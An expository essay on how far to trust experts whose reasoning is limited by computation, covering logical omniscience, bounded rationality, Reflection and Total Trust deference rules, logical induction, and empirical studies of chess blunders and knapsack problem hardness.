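# How far to trust an expert whose reasoning is limited by computation

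## Experts, computation and error

Deference means letting another person's judgement settle or shift one's own belief or decision without redoing their reasoning, as patients do with doctors and building owners do with engineers. The usual worries about deference concern the expert's character and standing. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* mentions people who have expert status but are misinformed, dishonest, or swayed by politics or funding. An expert with none of these faults can still be wrong, because working out what a body of evidence implies takes time, memory and search. A bounded expert is one who has too little of these to finish that work.

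### The floor and the press

A factory owner asks a structural engineer whether an upper floor will carry a new press. The engineer has the building's drawings, the sizes of the beams and the maker's data sheet for the press. A full calculation would take a day, because she would have to follow the load from each foot of the press through the slab to the beams and columns and then allow for vibration. She has ten minutes, so she treats the press as a weight spread evenly over the floor, compares it with the load the floor was built for, and reports that she is 90 per cent sure it will hold.

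Her 90 per cent is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that a day's work on the same papers would have lowered it to 70 per cent, and that further work would not have changed it. Then 70 per cent is the full-computation answer, the credence she would have on the same evidence after unlimited correct reasoning. Her computational error is the difference between the two, 20 percentage points.

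The day's work still leaves a good deal of doubt. The steel may have rusted behind the plaster, or the builders may not have followed the drawings, and calculations from the drawings won't reveal either. The information gap is the part of an expert's inaccuracy that comes from missing evidence, so further reasoning can't remove it. The owner can narrow this gap by opening up the ceiling. Paying for the rest of the engineer's day reduces only the computational error, so an owner who confuses the two may pay for more calculation when the doubt comes from missing evidence, or for an inspection when it comes from unfinished calculation.

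MacFie (2017) makes the same distinction in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*. People are unsure whether it will rain tomorrow because they have not observed tomorrow's weather, but they can also be unsure of a statement that their information already settles, because they have not reasoned far enough. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz gives the example of a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend then points out that the bishop can move to a certain square, which leaves two replies, and that both lose. The player already knew each of these facts but had not put them together, so the problem was "one of access, not ignorance". Similarly, the engineer has the information she needs in the drawings on her desk but has not worked out what follows from it.

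### Measuring a credence and its errors

The distance between 70 and 90 per cent depends on the scale. One scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A credence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.7 has 0.85, 0.9 has 2.20 and 0.99 has 4.60. The engineer's computational error is therefore 1.35 in log-odds. This scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add. If the owner starts at even odds and learns a fact nine times as likely to be true of a sound floor as of a weak one, his log-odds rise by ln 9, or 2.20, and he arrives at 90 per cent. A second, independent fact of the same strength also adds 2.20, but it raises his credence by only about 9 percentage points, to nearly 99 per cent.

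A single report is not enough to tell how good the engineer is at this kind of judgement. With many reports, we can check her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of the floors to which she gives 90 per cent, about nine in ten should hold. But a well-calibrated engineer can still make large computational errors. If four floors in five in her town can carry a press, she can be perfectly calibrated by telling every owner "80 per cent" without looking at the drawings. Her computational error may be large on almost every floor, since a full calculation would have put some of them near 99 per cent and others near 5.

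An expert's error can be split into bias, which persists on average, and noise, which varies from one judgement to the next. If the ten-minute method leaves out vibration, the engineer's quick answers about presses will be too high year after year, which is bias. If she would have answered 85 per cent on Monday and 94 on Thursday from the same drawings, the difference is noise. An owner who knows the size of the bias can subtract it, but for noise he can only give each report less weight, because noise has no consistent direction.

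An outsider can't easily find out any of this. Worsnip contrasts two conceptions of an expert: someone the public treats as an expert, and someone with a reliable record of being right. The owner can easily see an engineer's status, but it guarantees little about her reliability, which is what he wants. To check her record he needs some independent way of knowing the right answers, and if he had that he would have less need of an expert. Limited computation makes both her status and her record less informative, because a licence and buildings that have stayed up are mainly evidence about calculations she did in full, and only weak evidence about what she says after ten minutes.

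### Logical omniscience

The standard theory of rational belief does not allow for computational error. Its Bayesian form requires a person's credences to obey the laws of probability. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, explains that this means the person must have credence 1 in every logical truth and 0 in every logical falsehood, and must never be more confident in a claim than in anything it implies. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Someone who met it would know every consequence of what they believe, so an engineer would know the result of the day-long calculation as soon as she had read the drawings.

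Someone can have all the information needed to answer a question and still have good grounds for confidence in the wrong answer, because they have not finished the computation. For example, anyone who can divide can work out whether 8,633 is prime. Roughly one number in nine of this size is prime, so 11 per cent is a sensible starting credence. The last digit rules out 2 and 5 as factors, and the digits add up to 20, which rules out 3. Numbers of this size that pass those checks are prime about 41 per cent of the time. Ruling out 7 and 11 as well raises the figure above one half. A number that is not prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, here just under 93, so dividing by the 24 primes below that limit is enough to find the answer. Someone who has done 23 of those divisions and found a remainder each time has good grounds for being almost certain that 8,633 is prime.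 However, the last of the 24 primes is 89, and 89 × 97 = 8,633, so the number is not prime.

No evidence was missing at any stage and every step was correct, yet the extra work moved the credence steadily away from the truth until the last division. More computation does not guarantee a smaller error on a particular question, even when it helps on average.

Pettigrew sets out the two main Bayesian arguments for insisting on omniscience. The first concerns bets. A person with credence 0.95 that 8,633 is prime should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. The ticket cannot win, because 8,633 is not prime, and credences that commit their owner to a sure loss count as irrational. The second argument concerns accuracy. A credence of 0 is closer to the truth than 0.95 in every possible case, so nobody should hold 0.95. Both arguments imply that the person testing 8,633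 by division is irrational, even after 23 steps without a mistake. Pettigrew thinks this verdict is wrong. He gives the example of a first-year logic student filling in a four-row truth table, who is surely not irrational to grow more confident of the formula with each row.

Bayesian theory is also of little use to someone who has to act. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) imagine a choice between a sure 0.6 and an option that pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. A Bayesian can only recommend calculating the digit and choosing accordingly, but the calculation is very probably infeasible. If nobody can predict the digit better than a coin toss, the option is worth 0.5 on average, so the sensible choice is the sure 0.6. Reaching that answer requires assigning a probability to a digit whose value is already fixed.

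### Good, Hacking and Simon

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012), an essay from 1967, starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's admission that strict compliance with the theory would oblige a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Hacking's remedy, as Pettigrew develops it, is to change the list of possibilities used to test for a sure loss. A possibility stays on a person's list until that person rules it out by observation or reasoning. At step 23, the divider has not yet ruled out a world in which 8,633 is prime, so the bet is not a sure loss when tested against the divider's list. The 24th division rules that world out, much as seeing rain through the window rules out a dry afternoon.

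Schwarz doubts that such worlds explain anything, because it is hard to say what a world would be like in which the chess player's blunder was safe. Presumably the bishop could still move, and the two replies would still lose. Pettigrew takes no view on what these worlds are and requires only that each of them makes every statement in question true or false. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, instead represent one mind by a family of credence functions, each for a different situation in which the person has to choose, so that what a person can use depends on what they are attending to. Schwarz finds models of this kind more promising but still too crude, since people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight. The dispute matters more to a theory of mind than to the factory owner, who can use any account that lets the engineer be both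 reasonable and mistaken about the same drawings.

If experts could be excused for any amount of ignorance, a lazy expert would never be at fault. Pettigrew limits the excuse using a result from the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision if gathering and using it takes no time or effort. If reasoning is treated as a kind of evidence, the theorem shows when skipping it is a mistake. A person should do the 24th division if it takes no time or effort and the answer matters to a decision. If the time or effort outweighs the value of the answer, stopping is reasonable. Pettigrew still requires full omniscience of an ideal reasoner, who has no limits on processing or storage and so has no reason to stop.

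Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and won the Nobel prize in economics, proposed a different standard of rationality in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He wanted to replace "economic man", who calculates everything, with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity people really have. This idea is called bounded rationality, a phrase that first appeared in 1957, according to Competition Policy International. Simon's decision maker sets a level that counts as satisfactory, such as $15,000 for a house, and searches until something meets it. This can greatly reduce the computation needed. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 legal variations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 when he looked only for clearly won positions.

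Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes two ways to make a hard decision computable. One is to simplify the problem until it can be solved exactly. The other is to keep more of the real problem and accept an answer that is good enough. The engineer used the first when she treated the press as an evenly spread load. She would have used the second if she had considered its four feet and its vibration, and stopped at the first rough check that the floor passed. Both methods can be done in ten minutes, but they give wrong answers for different floors.

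A resource-rational reasoner makes the best use of its limited computation, which is a stricter standard than being "good enough". In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) trace the idea of taking computation into account to Good and Simon. They make it precise by having the agent choose an algorithm and reducing its payoff according to the running time. In one of their examples, the agent must say whether a number is prime. A correct answer scores 10 and a pass scores 1, but running past a deadline of about a million steps subtracts 10. A correct answer that comes late therefore scores 0 in total, less than an immediate pass.

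Even the best use of limited computation produces errors that an outsider can predict. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent who must guess a hidden bit, 0 or 1, from a series of signals, each more likely right than wrong, and who pays a small amount to read each one. Suppose each signal is right 70 per cent of the time and costs a tenth of the prize. Going with the majority of three signals raises accuracy only to 78 per cent. That gain is worth less than the two extra signals cost, so the best policy is to read the first signal and ignore the rest. To an outsider, the agent appears to give far too much weight to first impressions. Two such agents with slightly different starting beliefs can be given the same signals and reach opposite conclusions, because one stops reading early.

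### How much a report should count

MacFie observes that it makes no sense to ask for the best method of answering a single question, because a method has merit only over a range of questions. The best method for "is 8,633 prime?" is to say no, which takes no calculation. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly hold that no theory can lay down the best use of ten hours of computing on whatever problem comes along. They settle for agents that learn to choose well over a long run of decisions. This aim is close to that of logical inductors, which are algorithms that keep revising their probabilities for unproved mathematical statements. The factory owner therefore cannot know the engineer's error on his own floor without doing her day's work, but he can hope to know how ten-minute judgements by engineers like her tend to turn out on floors like his.

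The central question is how much an expert's report should change the listener's belief, given what the listener knows about how the expert computed it. Suppose two engineers look at the same drawings and both give a probability of 90 per cent, one after a day and the other after ten minutes. An owner who knows this but gives both estimates the same weight is ignoring the difference in how long they worked.

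The owner has several questions to settle, roughly in this order. He must decide what deferring would mean, since adopting the engineer's credence is different from letting her make the decision. He needs evidence about which tasks and conditions make experts err, so that he can tell where ten minutes is likely to be too little. He can then correct her figure, and a model of how she reached it helps him judge in which direction and how far. If he can check her past reports, he can use them to estimate the error, though a second engineer who learned the same shortcuts may well share it. If his own reasoning contradicts hers, he has to decide how much weight to give the disagreement. Finally, he can ask for her reasons, pay for the rest of the day or order an independent check, if the answer is worth the fee. An AI system faces the same questions when it consults a human expert, as does a language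 model whenever a user reports what a doctor or an engineer has concluded.

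## Copying an expert's opinion or letting the expert decide

The factory owner could defer to the engineer in two ways. He could adopt her 90 per cent as his own credence, or he could let her figures decide whether he installs the press. These differ when the expert doubts her own judgement, as an engineer who has had only ten minutes should.

### Reflection and the modest expert

Philosophers call the copying rule Reflection. Write π for the listener's credences and P for the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be. For every claim q, and every set of credences ρ that the expert might have, Reflection requires

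π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q).

The upright bar means "given that". On learning that the expert's credences are ρ, the listener should come to have exactly those credences.

The rule fails for a modest expert. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines a modest expert as one who is less than certain that she is the expert. "The expert" is a description here, like "the best judge of this floor", and someone can fit it without knowing that she does. The engineer may know that her credence is 90 per cent and still doubt that the best judge would give that figure.

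Dorst, in *Evidence*, gives an example in which either Imani or her colleague is the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while the colleague has credence 0.5 that Imani is. Suppose the colleague learns that the expert, whoever it is, has credence 0.5 that Imani is the expert. Reflection requires the colleague to have credence 0.5 as well. But Imani's credence is 1, so the expert must be the colleague, and the right credence that Imani is the expert is 0.

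In general, let ρ be the credences of a modest candidate. Because she is modest, she gives a probability below 1 to the claim that the expert's credences are ρ. A listener who learns that claim must give it probability 1, since any claim has probability 1 given itself. The listener and the expert then disagree about that claim, so Reflection fails. Anyone who obeys Reflection must therefore be certain that the expert is not modest.

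That would rule out deferring to many sensible people. Dorst argues that we need modesty to take disagreement seriously. Suppose two colleagues look at a pair of spoons, and one is confident that the top spoon is longer but learns that her colleague is not. If she were certain that the evidence supported her confidence, she would conclude that her colleague had misjudged it, and she would learn nothing about the spoons from the disagreement. The disagreement can change her opinion only if she already thought that she might have misjudged the evidence herself. The engineer has a more specific reason for doubt, because she knows which parts of the calculation she skipped.

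A common repair, New Reflection, replaces the expert's actual credences with those she would have if she learned that she was the expert: π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ). This removes the contradiction but places almost no limit on her actual credences. Dorst and colleagues imagine two possibilities and an expert who gives only 20 per cent to whichever is true. A listener who starts at 50 per cent satisfies New Reflection, because learning the expert's credences reveals which possibility is true, and she would become certain of it too if she learned the same thing. Yet she is an anti-expert, and the listener would lose every even-money bet if he let her choose which side he took.

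### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues say that a listener defers to an expert if, whatever decision he faces, he would rather use her credences than his own. He must choose before he knows what her credences are, much as someone grants a power of attorney before knowing what the attorney will do. He keeps his own goals, so the owner would combine the engineer's probabilities with his own view of how bad a collapse would be and how much an idle press would cost.

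This kind of deference turns out to be equivalent to a rule about estimates, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E(X | expert's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t.

E stands for the listener's estimate, which is the average of the values X might take, weighted by his credences. For example, X might be the load in tonnes at which the floor gives way. If the owner learns that the engineer's estimate is at least 12 tonnes, his own estimate should be at least 12. The rule also covers probabilities, because if X is 1 when the floor holds and 0 when it fails, an estimate of X is the probability that it holds. If a listener follows the rule for every quantity, then when he learns that the expert's estimate is at most t, his own estimate will also be at most t.

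Total Trust gives sensible answers about Imani. The expert's credence that Imani is the expert must be either 0.5 or 1. If the colleague learns that it is at least 0.5, she learns nothing new and stays at 0.5, which the rule allows. If she learns that it is at least 0.6, she can infer that Imani is the expert, so she moves to 1. Unlike a report of "at least 0.5", an exact report of 0.5 rules out the higher value. Dorst explains that learning an expert's exact credence can be evidence against a claim when it shows that the credence is lower than it might have been.

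The rule has to cover quantities as well as claims. Dorst had earlier proposed a version for claims only, but a computer search found a counterexample. The listener gives three possibilities credences of 17, 56 and 27 per cent. A contract pays 29 in the first, costs 3 in the second and costs 13 in the third, so he expects to lose 0.26 by signing. The expert might have any of three sets of credences, each of which gives the contract an expected gain of at least 0.3, so the expert would sign. The listener therefore expects to lose money by letting the expert decide, even though he passes every test on single claims.

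People defer to a structural engineer about some subjects, such as the strength of floors, but not about everything. The local version of Total Trust limits X to quantities in one subject area and requires both the "at least" rule and the "at most" rule for each quantity.

### A slightly overconfident forecaster

Within one subject area, it can be right to trust an expert without copying her opinion, even if she has no doubts about her own expertise. Suppose a farmer knows how a forecaster's reports relate to rain over 100 typical days:

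| Forecaster's report | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 25% | 52 | 13 | 25% |
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 40 of the 100 days, so before hearing a forecast the farmer's credence in rain is 40 per cent. A report of 75 per cent raises his credence to 70 per cent, so he violates Reflection, but he still satisfies Total Trust about rain. It rains on 27 of the 36 days when she reports at least 75 per cent, which is exactly 75 per cent of them. It rains on 13 of the 64 days when she reports at most 25 per cent, or about 20 per cent of them. The condition also holds at the other thresholds.

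Now suppose that each day someone offers the farmer a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72 per cent. With his prior credence of 40 per cent, he would refuse every time and gain nothing. If he bet according to the forecaster's figures, he would take the bet on 36 days, win 27 times, lose 9 times and end $108 ahead. He would do better still if he revised his own credence after each report and used that, because he would bet only on the six days when she was certain and end $168 ahead.

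For every take-or-refuse bet on rain, the farmer does at least as well on average by using the forecaster's figures as by using his prior credence. Let t be the chance of rain at which the bet breaks even. If he would have refused the bet on his prior credence, her figures change his choice only on days when she reports at least t. Total Trust ensures that the chance of rain on those days is at least t, so the extra bets do not lose on average. If he would have accepted the bet, her figures change his choice only on days when she reports less than t. The chance of rain on those days is below t, so the bets he avoids would have lost on average.

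If the forecaster were much more overconfident than this, the farmer would do better to ignore her. If it rained on only 18 of the 30 days when she reported 75 per cent, it would rain on 24 of the 36 days with reports of 75 per cent or more, or two days in three, and leaving the same bet to her would lose $192. Her perfect record on the six days when she is certain also makes up for her errors at 75 per cent, so someone deciding whether to rely on an expert's moderately confident reports needs to know how her most confident ones turn out.

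Dorst and colleagues give an example of the same kind with four equally likely cases. The claim is true in the first two cases, and the expert, who is certain of her own expertise, reports 100, 60, 60 and 0 per cent respectively. A listener who hears 60 per cent should be 50 per cent confident in the claim, but he still satisfies Total Trust about it.

### Better decisions and greater accuracy

Dorst and colleagues prove that, when deference covers every question, Total Trust holds exactly when the listener would prefer the expert's credences to his own for every decision. One half of the proof shows that whenever Total Trust fails, someone can construct a decision that the listener would rather make himself. Suppose the owner is considering a venture, and the engineer's estimate of its profit will be either $80,000 or $100,000. Total Trust fails, because on learning that her estimate was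 $100,000 he would expect a profit of only $90,000. Suppose he can also choose a fixed $95,000 instead of the venture. If he followed her estimate, he would choose the venture if she estimated $100,000 and the fixed sum if she estimated $80,000. He would expect to get $90,000 in the first case and $95,000 in the second, so he does better by taking the $95,000 whatever she estimates.

By another theorem, a listener totally trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity exactly when he expects it to be at least as accurate as his own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects their own estimate to score better than any other fixed estimate. Such a measure, squared error for example, gives people no reason to report anything but their real opinion.

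Total Trust can fail even when the listener expects the expert to have a smaller squared error on every quantity. In one of the paper's examples, the listener gives three possibilities 80, 10 and 10 per cent. He already knows that the expert will give at least 40 per cent to the claim that one of the last two is true, so learning that she does leaves him at 20 per cent, when Total Trust would require at least 40. If squared error were the only reasonable measure of accuracy, as some philosophers hold, expecting the expert to be more accurate would not be enough for trust. An expert can have a better average score than her client and still be the wrong person to rely on for some decisions.

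Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, confirms the link with a different proof. Molinari scores all of a person's estimates together, based on which gambles the person would wrongly accept or refuse.

The results are less complete for a single subject area. The accuracy theorem applies to one quantity at a time, so it covers local trust directly. For decisions, Dorst and colleagues show that preferring the expert's credences implies local Total Trust, but only conjecture the converse. The converse does hold in the simple case of the farmer's take-or-refuse bets.

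Global trust also requires each candidate's credences to be a mixture of what she would think if she learned that she was the expert and what the other candidates think. Dorst and colleagues suggest reading the first as her hunch and the second as the effect of her doubts. A small change in credences can break this condition. They compare two experts who differ only in that one candidate has moved a sixteenth of her credence from one possibility to another. Some listeners can totally trust the first expert, but no coherent listener can trust the second.

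### When credences are incoherent

These theorems assume that there are finitely many possibilities and that both the listener and the expert have coherent credences. The first assumption does little harm in ordinary cases, since the owner can list the ways a floor might fail. But the accuracy results may not extend to infinite cases. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020), which is not about deference, explains that if someone has finitely many credences and they are coherent, no rival credences are more accurate in every possible case. With infinitely many credences, coherence does not always guarantee this.

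Coherence is a bigger problem, because someone who is short of time may give inconsistent answers to related questions. Suppose the engineer, asked at different moments, gives a 70 per cent chance that the floor will hold and a 40 per cent chance that it will fail. If the owner bets on her figures, he should be willing to pay $70 for a ticket worth $100 if the floor holds and $40 for one worth $100 if it fails. He would spend $110 and get back $100 whether or not the floor held.

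But the argument about the farmer's bets used only the forecaster's report on rain, and didn't depend on whether that report agreed with her other opinions. Local trust on a single yes-or-no question can therefore be justified even when the expert is incoherent, provided her answers to that question are related to the truth in the right way. The owner may be able to rely on the expert's answer to "will it hold?" but have no safe way to combine it with her other answers.

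Letting an expert decide also involves more than using her probabilities. The theorem assumes that whoever decides will find the option with the highest expected value, given the expert's credences and the listener's goals. That is easy with two options. But if the owner asks the engineer to choose among forty places for the press, she may, like Simon's house buyer, check five and stop at the first that seems safe. Total Trust supports using her probabilities to compare all forty places, but not relying on a choice she made after comparing only five.

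Requiring the listener to be coherent causes a different difficulty, because a fully coherent owner would be logically omniscient and would never need to consult someone who had only done more arithmetic. Hacking's list of possibilities helps, since the owner's list can contain both a weak floor and a sound one even if the drawings settle which it is. His credences can be coherent over that list, and the theorems then apply to it. However, the theorems cover only a fixed list, and reasoning shortens the list by ruling possibilities out.

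### Trusting a later self

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies a reasoner whose credences change as it computes for longer. While a slow process proves theorems one by one, the reasoner assigns probabilities to statements that have not yet been proved. The paper treats each probability as a price. If the reasoner gives a statement 50 per cent, it will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy with a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits from these prices. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular late digit is 7, because a trader could profit without limit from persistently wrong prices.

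Logical inductors also learn to trust their later credences more than their present ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) says informally that if a reasoner learns it will later give a statement a credence above p, it should give the statement a credence of at least p now. This has the same form as Total Trust for a single claim, with the reasoner's later self as the expert. The later self has seen more proofs and had more time to think, but it need not have observed anything new about the world. The engineer would have the same kind of advantage after a full day with the same drawings.

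Copying the later credence exactly fails here as well. Consider the statement "my later credence in this statement will be below 50 per cent". If the reasoner learned that its later credence would be 49 per cent, it could work out that the statement was true and should move to 100 per cent, which would be more accurate than its later credence. Even if it learned only that its later credence would be above 50 per cent, it could tell that the statement was false and should move to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state their theorem with a slightly blurred threshold, so that a credence just above the threshold counts only partly as being above it.

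The theorem is of limited use to the factory owner. It holds only in the long run, and the paper calls the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It also covers only a reasoner's trust in its own later self, which follows the same method and sees the same proofs, so it gives the owner no reason to trust a different person. Cases like 8,633, where more work moved the credence away from the truth, can still happen, because self-trust is about what a reasoner should expect from further reasoning before it sees the result.

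Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a condition for saying that one computation is better informed than another. One set of beliefs dominates another if a third party, told both estimates of any bounded quantity, expects the truth to lie near the first set's estimate. This must hold whatever else the third party learns about the two sets of beliefs, within some technical limits. For example, if a day's work on the drawings gives 70 per cent and ten minutes gives 90, an owner for whom the longer calculation dominates would settle on about 70 and give the quick estimate no further weight. Requiring greater accuracy on every quantity would be too strict, because even learning a true fact will almost always make some estimates worse.

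Christiano is mainly interested in supervising AI systems. He calls a family of question-answering systems ascription universal if, for every computation, some member of the family gives answers that dominate any beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to that computation. No single system could dominate every computation, so the member may need somewhat more computing power than the computation it dominates. Someone who accepted that a system dominated a weaker computation would not expect that computation to trick it.

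Domination requires much more than Total Trust, because the third party must match the better-informed estimate rather than just end up on the same side of a threshold. It fails if the quick engineer might have noticed something that the slow one missed. It depends on how each computation works as well as on its output. Two programs may print the same number, one after a long calculation and the other because a programmer typed it in, and an observer may have good reason to trust only the first. The weakest part of the definition is the phrase "reasonably ascribe", which Christiano leaves informal. He presents the whole definition as preliminary.

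### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Philosophers also disagree about what listeners should do with their own reasons after hearing an expert's judgement. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, reviews the dispute and applies it to AI systems. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should replace the listener's reasons, a view called preemptionism. The main argument for it is that when the authority has a better track record than the listener, mixing in the listener's reasons risks making the result less accurate. Jennifer Lackey and others hold the total evidence view, on which the listener should treat the authority's judgement as a weighty reason alongside their other reasons. Lackey objects that preemptionism can trap people in communities with bad authorities, because people who have set aside their own reasons have little basis for questioning those authorities.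 Critics also point out that a layperson sometimes has a relevant reason that the authority has not considered.

The forecasting example shows a gap in the track-record argument. The forecaster's record shows that the farmer should prefer her figures, which earned $108, to his prior ones, which earned nothing. It doesn't show that he should prefer hers to the figures he reaches by taking her report into account, which earned $168. But he can do better than her only because he knows how often it rains when she reports 75 per cent. A listener who has to guess at an expert's errors may do worse than one who copies her. Preemptionism is therefore a sensible fallback for someone who knows little about either the subject or the expert's record, and Lange grants that it is most compelling for laypeople with no reasons of their own.

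Lange defends a total evidence view for AI. A user should withhold or reconsider deference if the question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise the user defers. In ordinary cases this gives the same result as preemptionism, but the user has to keep enough of their own judgement to notice the exceptions. Lange thinks few current AI systems would easily meet his standard for an authority, although some narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close.

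Computational error greatly widens the exception for reasons the expert hasn't considered. Zagzebski's view works best when the expert has already taken the listener's reasons into account. If the owner has done a rough calculation about the weight of the press, the engineer has probably done the same calculation better, and counting his as well would count the same reason twice. But an expert with too little time can have a piece of evidence without using it. The data sheet on the engineer's desk describes how the press vibrates, and she left vibration out of her answer. The owner needs to ask how she used the data sheet, because if he asks only whether she had it, he will wrongly conclude that her answer takes vibration into account.

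The owner should still consider how the engineer reached her verdict, because a ten-minute limit affects how far he should trust her 90 per cent. But he could also count the time limit twice. A modest engineer might have calculated 97 per cent and lowered it to 90 because she was in a hurry, and an owner who lowered it again for the same reason would be correcting too much. Before adjusting her figure, he should ask whether 90 per cent is the result of her rough calculation or what she believes after allowing for its roughness.

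## Which tasks and conditions make experts miscalculate

Before the engineer answers, the factory owner can estimate how likely she is to miscalculate by judging roughly how hard his question is, how much time and skill she has, and whether engineers who do this kind of work find out when they are wrong. Chess allows a clean comparison of the effects of difficulty, time and skill on miscalculation. Both players see the whole board and lack no evidence, so a move that throws away a certain win is purely a computational error.

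### Difficulty in chess endgames

Computers have solved every chess position with six pieces or fewer by working backwards from finished games. The results, called tablebases, list whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used tablebases to check moves from about 200 million amateur games on an internet chess server and about a million tournament games between top players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Excluding positions that were already lost left 24.6 million amateur moves and 880,000 by top players.

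Their basic measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its blunder potential is b/n, the chance that someone who moved at random would blunder. Real players do much better than that. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple formula describes them fairly well. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The blunder rate is then

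b / (c(n − b) + b).

The best fit is a c of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. If nine of ten legal moves are blunders, the amateur's rate is 9/(15 + 9), or 38 per cent. The formula gives these rates for other positions:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8% |

A top player in the most dangerous positions therefore blunders more often than an amateur in the safest. In the moves actually played, players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Among amateurs, an extra 0.2 of blunder potential raised the blunder rate more than an extra 600 rating points lowered it, even though the rating formula expects a player with that advantage to score about 97 per cent against the weaker player.

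Anderson and colleagues then tested how well each kind of information predicts whether a move will be a blunder. They used 600,000 moves, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Predictions based on blunder potential alone were right 73 per cent of the time, and adding measures of difficulty such as how easily the opponent could go wrong on the next move raised this to 75 per cent. Predictions based only on the players' ratings were right 55 per cent of the time, and those based only on the time left on the clock were right 53 per cent of the time. Adding ratings or time did not improve predictions that already used the difficulty measures.

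Ratings predict the winner of a game well because small differences in skill add up over many moves, but they are a much weaker guide to any one move. A client has a similar problem when he relies on an engineer's reputation for a single verdict, since her reputation reflects many jobs.

Skill matters more when the position is held fixed. Within each of 25 positions that had produced more than 500 blunders, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62 per cent accuracy on average. A client choosing an engineer is closer to this situation, because he can't change his floor but can choose who looks at it.

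Blunder potential is of little use as an advance warning, because calculating it requires the tablebase, which already contains the right answer. But Anderson and colleagues also tested whether people could spot danger without the tablebase. They showed 720 visitors from chess forums pairs of positions, with the players' ratings and remaining times, and asked in which one White had blundered. The visitors were right 69 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for the researchers' model. People can therefore predict other people's mistakes to some extent, but these visitors knew more about chess than the factory owner knows about beams.

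### Measures of hardness

The review *Uncertainty and computational complexity* points out that it takes experiments to find out whether problems that are hard for computers are also hard for people, because nobody has a full description of how the brain computes. Researchers have tested this with the knapsack problem, in which a person must choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit.

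An obvious method, called greedy, is to keep taking the item with the most value per kilogram that still fits. Suppose a bag holds 10 kg, and the items are a lamp that weighs 6 kg and is worth $9 and two clocks that each weigh 5 kg and are worth $7. The greedy method takes the lamp, has no room for a clock and ends with $9. The best choice is the two clocks, worth $14. If someone puts one clock in first and then continues greedily, the lamp no longer fits but the other clock does. Sahni-k is the number of items that someone must place correctly before the greedy method can complete the best selection, which is 1 in this example. A higher Sahni-k means more combinations to try and more to hold in memory.

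In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. Participants found the best set in 37.4 per cent of attempts, with success rates ranging from under 3 per cent on the hardest problem to 74 per cent on the easiest. The success rate fell as Sahni-k rose. Eight problems is a small sample, but an earlier experiment with 124 people had found the same relation on the same problems. Like blunder potential, Sahni-k can't be used to warn an expert in advance, because nobody can calculate it without knowing the best set.

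In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) tested a measure of a problem's hardness that can be calculated without knowing the answer. They used three yes-or-no tasks. In the first, a knapsack task, people had to say whether any set of six items within the weight limit reached a target value. In the second, they had to say whether a route through 20 cities could be shorter than a given length. In the third, they saw rows of light bulbs, each with three switches beneath it, and had to say whether some setting of five variables would light every bulb. Average accuracy on each task was between 83 and 87 per cent.

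The measure, typical-case complexity, depends on how tightly the requirements constrain the answer. A randomly generated puzzle almost always has a solution when there are few bulbs for the number of variables, and almost never when there are many. The chance is about half at a threshold in between, and computer algorithms need the most time on average for puzzles near it. People also did worse near the threshold on all three tasks, and they took longer there on the route and bulb tasks, where they could choose when to stop.

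Typical-case complexity describes a group of random puzzles, so two puzzles with the same score may differ a good deal. Franco and colleagues also used a measure for individual puzzles, called instance complexity. For the knapsack task it is

|target value − best attainable value| / total value of all items.

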